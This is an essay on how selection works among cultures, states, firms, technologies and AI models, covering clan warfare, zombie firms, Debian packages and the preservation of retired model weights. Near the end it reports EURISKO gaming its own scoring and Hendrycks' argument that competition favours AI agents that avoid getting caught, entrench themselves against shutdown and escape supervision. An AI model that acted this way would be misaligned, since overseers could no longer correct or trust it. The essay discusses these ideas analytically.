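If a population of engineered microbes fails, its manufacturer can regrow it from frozen stock. Countries, companies and religions cannot be restored from a stored copy, so people usually protect them by guaranteeing their survival. Treaties and alliances deter conquest, governments and banks rescue failing firms, and peace and medicine preserve small cultures that war or famine might once have destroyed. These protections do not make the groups copy themselves exactly, and they rarely fix each group's share of people or resources. The groups can still grow at different rates, borrow from one another and exchange members.

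### How customs spread between groups

A custom can become more common in four ways. Groups without it may die out, outsiders may copy it, people may move to places that have it, or the people who follow it may have more children.

The Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are an example of the first. Nuer customs about bridewealth (the payment from a groom's family to the bride's) helped them hold together larger tribes, which could raise larger forces. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) describes how the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka survived and joined Nuer tribes. This would undermine selection between groups if the differences were genetic, because the losers would bring their genes with them. But newcomers can drop their old customs and adopt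 those of the winners.

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how fast a beneficial custom can spread through the extinction of groups. They used anthropologists' records of warfare among clans in New Guinea, where a clan that lost a war often scattered and its members joined relatives elsewhere. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their estimate that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the region, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a population by extinction alone.

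A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose that clans with the custom never die out, that a fraction *e* of the others do so in each generation, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation. To go from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes

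t = ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

generations.

| Clans without the custom lost per generation | Years for the custom to spread from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 |
| 10% | 1,040 |
| 16.7% | 600 |
| 31.3% | 290 |

These are best cases, because they assume the custom protects a clan completely. If it only halved a clan's risk, the 600 years would become about 1,150.

Turchin, who studies the history of large societies, adds that the size of the group matters. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so language groups must rarely have died out, even if clans often did. Wars there could therefore select among customs that differed between clans, but hardly at all among customs shared by all speakers of a language.

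### Faster spread by copying and moving

Boyd and Richerson later modelled a faster route in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, which deals with norms that benefit people only when enough of their neighbours follow them. Suppose some villages settle disputes by compensation and others by feud. Two people who both expect compensation each get a payoff of 1.5, two who both expect a feud each get 1, and a mismatched pair get nothing. Expecting compensation then gives a higher average payoff than expecting a feud only if more than 40% of the village already expects compensation. A lone reformer in a feuding village does badly, so the village can go on feuding.

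But a village that has settled on compensation is visibly better off than the feuding village next door. If people in the feuding village sometimes copy their more successful neighbours, they may push the share who favour compensation there past 40%, after which the rest have reason to follow. The next village can then change in the same way. The norm spreads about as fast as people copy one another, and no village has to die out. A village can also combine norms from different neighbours. Contact has to be frequent enough for the norm to spread to the next village, but not so frequent that the feuding majority draws the first village back into feuding.

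Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks whether this is really group selection, since the norm must also benefit individuals in the new group. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, objects more broadly that people judge the norms around them and reshape them for their own ends, rather than simply absorbing them. Those ends often coincide with the group's, particularly in wartime. By Price's definition this is selection whatever we call it, because a preference can cause selection as well as a war can. But Smith's point does affect what the selection favours, since a norm that spreads because people like it may not help the group survive.

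Migration works in a similar way if newcomers adapt. In Boyd and Richerson's 2009 model, people move to groups that are doing well and adopt their customs, so those groups grow and their customs spread. If newcomers don't adapt, migration has the opposite effect. In simulations for *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, people who didn't cooperate moved into a cooperative group because it was prosperous, and cooperation there disappeared.

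Guaranteeing the survival of groups prevents only their extinction. How much that matters depends on whether outsiders can see what makes a group successful. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of gangs of lobster fishers. Neighbours can see the antennas on a gang's boats and buy radios too. They can't see its bookkeeping system, so a good one may spread only if gangs without it fail or gangs with it expand. Protecting every gang from failure would therefore do little to stop the spread of radios, but it could greatly slow the spread of good bookkeeping.

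### States with fixed borders

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that between 1816 and 1945 a state died about every three years, and that around a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now, so at the same rate per state, the world today would lose about one a year.

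Since 1945 the conquest of a whole recognised state has become very rare. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped to write into the UN Charter. Nuclear weapons and trade also made conquest less attractive.

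State death may never have been good at selecting for well-run states. Fazal found that states between two rivals were especially likely to die, as Poland did when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it between 1772 and 1795. Other states can't copy or avoid copying a location as they can an institution. About half the states that died violently later came back, often because their people resisted. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, finds that states that win conflicts don't last longer than others. If so, conquest removed many states but selected only weakly for the traits that win wars.

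Lemke also questions how much changed in 1945. His data include "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without international recognition (the political scientist Gleditsch gives Somaliland as an example). In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, Lemke finds that contenders have died less often since 1945 but that recognised states have not. This fits poorly with Fazal's explanation, because the norm against conquest is supposed to protect recognised states. Events in the rich world may explain much of the fall in state death.

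Where borders have held, states have replaced conquest with other kinds of interference. The Soviet Union installed a new government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal counts some occupations that leave borders unchanged, such as the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths. Outsiders have also prolonged civil wars in weak states, as South Africa did in Angola. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, reports that small land seizures have persisted while large conquests have waned.

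Safe borders can also protect bad governments. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. A century earlier, a state as weak as his might not have survived.

Fixed borders nearly fix each state's share of the world's land, but not its share of the world's people. In 1950 Nigeria had about five times as many people as Bulgaria, and now it has more than thirty times as many. States also go on copying one another's policies, so a policy can spread without conquest. France introduced value-added tax in 1954, and more than 170 countries now have one.

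The protection may not last. Fazal argued in *Conquests Are Back* (2025) that the norm against conquest was crumbling. Russia has been trying to subdue Ukraine since 2022, though Cecire, in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine* (2026), judges Russia's demands unachievable after almost five years of fighting.

### Firms that expect a rescue

Firms in a market usually fail far more readily than states collapse. For example, British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but by 1900 German firms with university-trained chemists and their own research laboratories dominated the world market. A government can weaken selection among firms by refusing to let them fail.

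After Hungary's 1968 reforms, state-owned firms were supposed to pursue profit, but those that lost money year after year did not go bankrupt. The state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, cheap credit or higher official prices. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a **soft budget constraint**. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to live within its income or close. Under a soft one, managers expect someone else to pay, which changes their behaviour even in years when the firm needs no rescue.

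Even a competent, honest lender may do best to rescue a project that it should never have financed, as the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin pointed out in 1995. If a bank has already spent 100 on a factory that will be worth 60 once it spends another 40, the whole project loses 80. But the bank can't recover the first 100, so it gains 20 by finishing the factory. Managers who foresee this can start bad projects knowing that the bank will pay to finish them.

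Selection among protected firms continues, but it can favour connections over efficiency. Suppose an efficient firm and a well-connected firm start with the same amount of capital. The efficient one earns 10% a year and the well-connected one loses 5%. If their capital changes only through these gains and losses, the efficient firm will own 81% of the combined total after ten years. Now suppose the government takes 8 percentage points of growth a year from the efficient firm and gives them to the other. The efficient firm then grows by 2% a year and the well-connected one by 3%, so after ten years the well-connected firm is slightly larger. In the terms of Price's equation, growth now covaries negatively with efficiency and positively with connections.

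Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that taxes and subsidies had removed most of the link between the profit a firm earned and the profit it kept. Kornai observed that managers in such a system pay more attention to the ministry than to their customers, because the ministry decides their income.

Market economies have soft budgets too. Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell (2006) compared 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with similar unconnected firms. Governments bailed out about 11% of the connected firms and 4% of the others. After the bailouts, the rescued firms with connections did worse than those without.

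Economists call a firm a "zombie" if it can't cover its costs but lenders keep it going. In Japan after the crash of the early 1990s, banks often lent more to such firms to avoid admitting that the old loans had gone bad. *Unnatural Selection*, a 2005 paper by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, describes this practice and finds that the firms in the worst condition were more likely to get extra credit, especially from banks that were themselves short of capital. A firm's survival therefore depended partly on how much its failure would embarrass its bank.

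Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) looked for Japanese firms that paid less interest than the safest borrowers should have. By this test, roughly 30% of the listed firms in their study were "zombies" in the early 2000s, kept alive by banks. Industries with more zombies created fewer jobs and had lower productivity, and their healthy firms invested less. The zombies kept workers and customers that new firms would have needed. In the same way, immortal machines that have filled the available room leave none for better machines.

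Economists disagree, however, about how much zombie firms harm healthy ones. Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini have argued that the usual way of measuring the harm is biased. A slump in an industry turns some healthy firms into zombies. This also changes the makeup of the healthy group, so comparing the two groups can mislead.

Few of these firms are permanently safe from failure. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements followed listed firms in 14 rich countries. They classed a firm as a zombie if it had poor prospects and had for some time earned too little to pay its interest. The share of zombies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. About a quarter of them eventually left the market and about 60% recovered, though the recovered firms stayed weak and often relapsed. So for most firms in market economies, support delays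 selection and changes its direction a little, whereas the Hungary that Kornai described came closer to guaranteeing survival.

### Cultures that grow by having children

Some religious groups have grown very quickly without conquest and with few converts. The Amish, a North American Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, grew from about 178,000 people in 2000 to 401,000 in 2024, according to researchers at Elizabethtown College. At that pace, their population doubles about every 20 years. Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, grew from about 750,000 in 2009 to 1.39 million in 2024, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. At that pace, their population doubles about every 17 years.

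Growth of this kind depends on both the number of births and how many children stay. If women have *f* children on average and a fraction *s* of them stay in the group as adults, the group multiplies by roughly *fs*/2 per generation. About 85% of Amish children join the church. With six children per woman, the Amish population would multiply by 2.55 per generation, doubling about every 21 years if a generation lasts 28 years. It would stop growing only if two thirds of the children left. Estimates for people raised as Haredim in Israel suggest that very roughly one in seven leaves.

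Differences in how many people leave can also cause selection *within* such groups. In the Amish settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that one of the stricter churches lost about 3% of its children, while the more liberal New Order lost about 40%. If women in both had six children, the stricter church would multiply by 2.9 per generation and the New Order by 1.8. The Amish may therefore become stricter on average, even if no church changes its rules.

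Births can change a country's religious makeup within a lifetime. In the United States, conservative Protestant churches grew during the twentieth century while mainline churches, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians, shrank. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde (2001) found that 76% of the change, among people born between 1903 and 1973, came from conservative women having more children and having them earlier, although many people attribute the change to conversion.

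Extrapolating for centuries is much riskier. The Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America, grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, when women had more than ten children on average. At the same rate of growth there would have been about 165,000 by 2020, but there were nearer 50,000, because families had become much smaller. Haredi women in Israel have between six and seven children on average, down from about seven and a half in the early 2000s. Both the Amish and the Haredim also depend on the society around them. Many Amish now earn their living from outside customers instead of farming, and many Haredi families rely partly on public payments, which would be harder to fund if most taxpayers were Haredim.

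### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

In 2024 Robin Hanson began arguing that modern societies have weakened selection among cultures so much that they are going wrong. He made the argument first in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay for Quillette, and then in a talk. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* discusses the essay, and a listener outlines the talk in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*. Hanson's post *Our Big Oops* is the fullest short version of the argument.

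Hanson compares a culture to a car, whose driver has to see the road and correct the steering quickly enough for the speed and the bends. A culture stays on the road if variety among cultures and selection between them are enough to correct for changes in the environment and changes that arise inside the culture. Hanson calls these internal changes "drift". They can be random, or they can be a return to habits that come easily to people and that earlier selection had suppressed.

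In this account, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. The environment changed slowly, and war, famine and disease punished mistakes. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture of the world's elites. The economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change customs on purpose. Wealth and peace have made it rare for a culture to die. Cultures are now selected mainly through differences in family size, which take centuries to have an effect.

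Technology and business practices are an exception, because one firm can try something new without persuading everyone else. Hanson worries about norms that individuals can't easily change alone, such as when to marry, how many children to have and whom to admire. The clearest symptom is low fertility. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to nearly stop. After a few centuries, the Amish, the Haredim or groups like them would make up most of the world's population. (If about 400,000 Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number eight billion in about 290 years.) They too might then become rich, peaceful and uniform, and their norms might start to drift.

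A simple model shows the effect of weaker selection. Suppose a norm drifts from its best value by a random step each generation, and selection then removes a fraction *k* of the accumulated distance. The norm will typically be about 2.3 steps from its best value if *k* is 10%, and about 7 steps if *k* is 1%. But if the environment moves one step in the same direction each generation, the norm trails by 1/*k* steps, which is 10 steps when *k* is 10% and 100 when it is 1%. Weak selection is therefore much more dangerous when the world keeps changing in the same direction than when norms only drift at random. This supports Hanson's emphasis on the speed of modern change.

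### Where the argument is weak

The New Guinea evidence suggests that neighbours replaced a culture that went wrong more slowly than Hanson claims for peasant cultures. Even with a sixth of clans dying out in each generation, a good custom needed many centuries to spread through the extinction of other clans, and whole language groups hardly ever died out. If past cultures were well adapted, it was probably mostly because people copied what they saw working. Peace doesn't prevent this copying, and schools, travel and television make it easier.

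The argument about variety is stronger. Copying between groups can improve a norm only if some group has a better one. If everybody followed the same elite, there would be no competing norms to select among. The world is probably not that uniform, since its cultures still differ greatly in religion, family life and attitudes to authority. Hanson treats the loss of variety and the weakening of selection as separate trends, and they would need different remedies.

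Hanson offers no attractive remedy for either. Dividing the world into many isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would cause terrible harm. In Hanson's view, human-level AI would add to selection among cultures only if it were free to develop its own cultures.

Some readers dispute the standard of success. One asked why people should treat their present values as better than the ones their culture will drift towards, since culture produced both. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is true, but it gives people no reason to want descendants who have abandoned everything they cared about. For example, a liberal who adopted Amish customs to have a lasting lineage would not be passing on liberalism.

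Whether a culture is reproducing itself also depends on whether newcomers count as its descendants. Imagine a secular majority whose women have 1.5 children each, living beside a religious minority whose women have six, of whom 15% leave for the majority. A thousand secular adults have 750 children, so they need 250 newcomers to keep up their numbers. A religious community of about 560 adults would supply them. The secular culture could then last as long as its neighbour kept losing children to it, even though its own members had too few children to replace themselves. Low fertility alone therefore doesn't prove that a culture is maladaptive.

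The other symptoms Hanson lists, such as heavy regulation, overspending on medicine and rising mental illness, are even harder to assess. They may well be bad for people, but to show that they are maladaptive in Hanson's sense, someone would need evidence that groups with more of them lose members or followers to groups with less.

### Telling drift from selection of another kind

Small families could have become normal in several ways. The norm might have shifted by chance. People might have copied it from others they admired, in which case selection favoured it for a reason unrelated to the number of children. Or people everywhere might have responded separately to the same conditions, such as lower child mortality and the cost of schooling, without the norm spreading between them.

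Researchers can test whether chance explains a change in a custom's popularity when they have good records of it. Mitchell Newberry and colleagues did this in 2017 for English verbs with two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They worked out how much the frequency of each form would fluctuate if speakers copied one another at random, and compared this with the changes in a large collection of American texts. Only six of the 36 verbs had changed in a way that chance couldn't easily explain, and random copying was enough to explain most of the others.

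The change in fertility doesn't look like drift. Fertility has fallen in nearly every country, whereas norms drifting independently would have raised it in some and lowered it in others. This evidence is weaker if all those countries were copying the same elite, because they would then count as one case rather than two hundred. Hanson could also reply that the elite's own norm drifted and everyone else followed.

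Evidence on copying comes from places that an influence reached at different times. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread of the Globo television network across Brazil. Among the leading female characters aged 50 or under in its soap operas, about 72% had no children and 21% had only one. After the signal reached an area, women there had fewer children than similar women who couldn't yet receive it. In Europe, the historical decline in fertility often followed language borders more closely than differences in wealth. In Belgium, fertility fell earlier in French-speaking districts than in neighbouring Dutch-speaking ones. These findings are hard to explain by chance or by economic conditions alone. They suggest that selection among norms has continued, and that prestige and ease of contact determine which norms spread.

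To find out whether the winners are maladaptive, researchers would have to follow groups over several generations and count births, departures and converts separately, as Hout, Greeley and Wilde did for American Protestants. They would also need to compare rich, peaceful societies with different norms. Israel is a useful case because even its non-Haredi Jewish women have well over two children on average. If other rich countries begin to shrink and copy whatever Israel does differently, imitation can still correct a norm without any culture dying. If they see the difference for several generations and none can copy it, Hanson's diagnosis will look much more plausible.

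## What is selected among technologies when every design can be stored?

A custom usually has to be practised somewhere for other people to copy it, but a technology can be revived from a drawing, a patent or one surviving example, even if nobody has made it for a century. If engineers put every design in a well-kept archive, the designs are guaranteed to survive, and digital files can also be copied exactly. But an archive doesn't give each design a fixed share of workshop time, computing time or attention, which stay scarce however cheap storage becomes.

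Storage can even make competition for use harsher. Suppose inventors add 1,000 designs a year to an archive that never loses any, and people can use only 100 designs at a time. After ten years one design in 100 is in use, and after a century one in 1,000. If a fraction *p* of the designs gets all the use, in equal amounts, the opportunity for selection is

I = (1 − p)/p

which is 99 after ten years and 999 after a century. If the archivists threw out every unused design at the end of each year, the 100 survivors would compete only with the 1,000 newcomers, and the figure would stay at 10.

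A stored design can also be revived after it falls out of use. Collins's *The evolution of cornets* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says that nature "does not hoard innovations for later use" because a trait with no immediate advantage is too burdensome to maintain. Unused genes also accumulate mutations, since selection no longer removes the damaged copies. At one error per 100 million bases per generation, a gene of 1,000 bases has about a 63% chance of picking up at least one error within 100,000 generations. A file with a checksum and a few spare copies doesn't decay like this, but it can become useless if nobody has the tools to build the design or a computer that can run the file.

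### Cornets that came back

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge collects cornets, small relatives of the trumpet, and has studied their history much as he would study fossils. He first drew a family tree of 36 cornets based on 17 features, such as the type of valve. In such a tree, branches split but never rejoin. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post on the research, reports that his tree looked more like a bush, because features that appeared in one line of instruments turned up in many others at once.

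In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin replaced the tree with a network of 39 cornets. They built trees from the same data by two methods and used a third to find cross-links where a feature might have passed between lines. They then added the cross-links to one of the trees and deleted any that no single feature supported. According to *Cornets*, others probably could not repeat this procedure, so the exact pattern of links is uncertain. The instruments were chosen to cover the full range of designs, so the sample can show which features crossed between lines but not how quickly each one spread.

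Some borrowing is on record, so the case for it doesn't depend on the network. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. The change caught on almost at once in Britain and slowly in France. By the 1860s makers were also using the new bell position on cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve. A new feature had entered an old line, which can't happen when features pass only from parent to offspring.

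Courtois's most successful model had a deep bend in the tubing called a shepherd's crook. Other makers copied it for nearly half a century, but around 1900 it almost disappeared. Eldredge found no better instrument that had displaced it and attributes its decline to taste. Makers have since been able to revive the shepherd's crook because old horns, catalogues and patent drawings survived.

The winner here depends on whether one counts models or features. Courtois's model lost nearly all its share of new cornets around 1900, but the left-hand bell later became standard on cornets and trumpets. In Price's terms, a feature and the model that introduced it can have quite different fitnesses, especially when makers can borrow features freely.

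### What Debian is built on

Software is an even better test of storage, since copying a program takes almost no effort. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from separate programs called packages. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a Modular Software Network*, followed Debian through its first ten major releases, starting in 1996. They recorded dependencies, where one package needs another to work, and conflicts, where one package prevents another from being installed.

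| | First release | Tenth release | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 448 | 28,245 | 63-fold |
| Dependencies | 539 | 101,521 | 188-fold |
| Conflicts | 28 | 4,755 | 170-fold |

Over the ten releases, the average number of other packages that a package depended on directly rose from 1.2 to 3.6. To measure the effect of conflicts between packages, Fortuna and colleagues simulated a computer that installs packages in random order. It rejects any package that conflicts with one already installed or needs one already rejected. The share of packages the simulated computer could install fell from about 96% in the first release to 71% in the last. Because of the conflicts, nobody could have run the whole collection on one machine, even with unlimited disk space. Designs already installed can therefore prevent a stored design from being used.

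The conflicts would have done more damage if they had been scattered at random. Debian's packages form modules, groups whose members depend mostly on one another, and the share of conflicts within a single module rose from 50% to 74%. Two rival mail servers, for example, might conflict with each other but not with a spreadsheet. When the researchers shuffled the dependencies but kept the number per package the same, the computer could install significantly fewer packages in eight of the ten releases. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (2020) also found that packages came to reuse more of one another's code while the system became more modular and less likely to collapse as a whole.

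A few packages were necessary to most of the others, and new packages mainly depended on those few. Removing one of them would break thousands of others, which protects it in much the same way as joining a gene to an essential one protects the gene in yeast.

The most widely needed packages were not necessarily the best. Suppose two equally good packages each start with one dependent, and each new program picks one with probability proportional to the number of dependents it already has. In the long run, each package's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between zero and 100%. There is a one-in-five chance that one of the two ends up with more than 90%, through early luck alone. Dependency counts can't distinguish such luck from selection for quality, and they don't measure how many people ran each package.

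Debian also drops packages from one release to the next, and the number it dropped grew exponentially. Anyone can still download old packages from Debian's archive, so a dropped package mostly loses upkeep, but that loss is considerable. In the almost three years between Debian 3.0 and 3.1, volunteers updated 73% of the packages in the older release. A dropped package gets no such updates, so it is prone to the software rot that Hanson described.

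### Competition without theft

Debian's volunteers decide together what goes into a release. A more open system would let programs compete for computing time, and what selection then favoured would depend on the rules. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, compared living things, markets and programs to find out which rules would produce useful software. (This is the same Drexler who argued that a machine could copy itself without being able to evolve.)

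They ask which strategies in each system are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once a strategy is common, no rival can invade. Their simplest example is a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. In each move, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move.

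Over 200 moves, two copies of Tit for Tat score 600 each and two constant defectors score 200 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector wins by 204 to 199. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors therefore does slightly worse than they do, but Tit for Tat does better on average once more than about one player in 400 uses it. Defectors can't get back into a population of Tit for Tat players, where they would score 204 against the others' 600. But if the population includes enough programs that always cooperate, defectors can thrive for a while by exploiting them.

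In nature, animals can take food by force, and Miller and Drexler find that the stable strategy there is "teeth and armor". Predators get better at catching prey, prey get better at escaping, and both use up resources in the contest. Plants compete wastefully too. A tree's trunk serves largely to lift it above other trees, and if all of them stayed low, they would get the same light with much less wood.

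In an idealised market, nobody can take anything without the owner's consent or forge another's trademark. Police and courts enforce such rules imperfectly among people, but in a computer the rules can be part of how the system works. Encapsulation lets other programs reach a program's data only through the operations it offers them, and cryptography can protect money and trademarks. A program then has to offer something in return for what it gets, and the stable strategy becomes "productive and wary", which means making things that others will pay for and checking what it buys, because fraud is still possible.

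None of this preserves any particular program. Producers still compete for customers, and those that fail go broke. The rules affect only how one program can gain on another. A program can grow by serving customers better than its rivals but not by seizing their memory, so selection continues but favors a different kind of program.

A program called EURISKO shows why the rules have to cover rewards as well as theft. Its inventor, Douglas Lenat, filled it with rules of thumb that created and judged one another, and those with the highest scores for "interestingness" got the most computing time. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others had judged interesting. Lenat responded by making some of the judging rules unchangeable, which also prevented them from improving.

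Miller and Drexler would instead charge the rules for computing time in a currency that none of them can create. If two rules together hold 200 credits and spend 10 a round on computing, they run out after 20 rounds, however often they pay each other. They can last longer only if someone outside the pair buys what they make.

Encapsulation and a fixed currency don't prevent fraud, monopolies, slumps or the neglect of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. A computer can block theft by a simple local test, but to recognise a fraud it would have to understand what the seller promised. Debian's most widely needed packages are nearly public goods, because thousands of programs rely on them for free. In Miller and Drexler's market, each use might carry a small fee, which would fund the packages' upkeep but might also discourage people from building on them.

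The paper presents its conclusions about complex systems as hypotheses to test, and some of its assumptions are optimistic. Encapsulation stops force only where the software has no exploitable flaws. Selection could also act on the rules themselves. Miller and Drexler imagine programs choosing among several legal systems, each of which could be copied and altered, so the systems that attract the most programs would spread. A legal system might attract programs by being fair or by letting them cheat outsiders.

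### AI models that are kept but not offered

Companies that make AI models now store designs that almost nobody can use. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Storing them is cheap, but answering the public's questions takes computers that are always ready. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. Storing the weights costs $480 a year, while keeping one server ready at $20 an hour costs about $175,000 a year.

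In November 2025 the company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily in its own work from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). It did not commit to keeping these models available to users, because the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, but it hopes to make past models available again at some point. Requests to a retired model fail (*Model deprecations*). On Anthropic's own platforms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in its version name, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027.

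Anthropic has already made one exception. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users of its chat service can still select the model, and developers can request access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose to do this partly because users loved the model and partly because it interests researchers. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

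OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. OpenAI (2026) says that some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the older model's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

| Model and date | Kept? | Available? | Used? |
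|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | By 0.1% of users a day |
| Claude Opus 3, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, though retired | By those who select or request it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2026 | Yes | Not on Anthropic's platforms | Not on Anthropic's platforms |

Out of 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. The figure also reflects limited access, since only paying users could select GPT-4o after its return. A company can therefore withdraw a model because of low use that its own restrictions helped cause.

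Users' attachment brought GPT-4o back for about six months but didn't prevent its second removal. The #keep4o community demanded renewed access and the public release of the weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were building substitutes. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described similar distress over a later model.

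Developers whose software relied on GPT-4o kept it longer than ChatGPT's users did, because OpenAI left versions of it running in its API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two general-purpose text versions on 14 January 2027, eleven months after those users lost access. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. As in Debian, a design seems more likely to survive if other things are built on it, but developers also pay for what they use, and that income may have mattered as much.

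Some of what people liked about GPT-4o survived its removal from ChatGPT. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which it improved the personality and added ways to adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Features passed to other models while the original went out of use, as happened with Courtois's bell. This kind of selection favours what users enjoy, which isn't always good for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls GPT-4o "overly agreeable", and a customer who likes agreement may be less wary than Miller and Drexler's market requires.

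The campaign to save GPT-4o continued into the autumn. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a plan that one supporter published on 7 October. The supporter asks OpenAI to release the weights of retired models under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. Anyone with suitable hardware could make it available, and OpenAI could no longer easily withdraw it. Someone would still have to pay for the computers, and most people might keep choosing newer models.

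## Are AI systems under Darwinian selection if people decide which are copied?

Unless a company releases a model's weights, it alone decides how many copies to run. It copies a finished model exactly onto thousands of machines, but the model's share of use depends on what customers want and what the company will pay to run. This is selection by Price's definition, since some models spread more than others. Writers who accept that disagree about what it will produce. Some expect machines that put their own spread ahead of human interests, while others compare AI development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which has mostly made animals more useful and easier to handle.

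### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known modern case for this idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different purposes. New agents will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, imitate rivals and reuse data. He also expects some agents to spread more than others.

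Selection does not require literal reproduction. Microsoft replaced its browser Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product.

Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that increases an agent's own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, a company is more likely to still be running an AI system in ten years if switching it off would disrupt daily work. Similarly, an agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", and may earn its owner less. Competition would push companies towards the less scrupulous agent and towards less supervision. Because AI generations can be very short, this could happen within years.

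The definition of selfishness here is broad enough to cover an AI system that takes over someone's job, even if the system obeys every instruction. By that definition, spreadsheets were selfish towards bookkeepers. Selection favours whatever increases its own spread, so the claim that it favours selfishness in this sense is nearly true by definition. The alarming predictions are about deception and the pursuit of power, which depend on what the environment rewards.

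Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative and grants that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition that drives it. He proposes designing agents' goals carefully, limiting what agents may do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are minimal and that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His premises require only that some variants spread more than others, but his conclusion relies on what *blind* selection does to wild animals.

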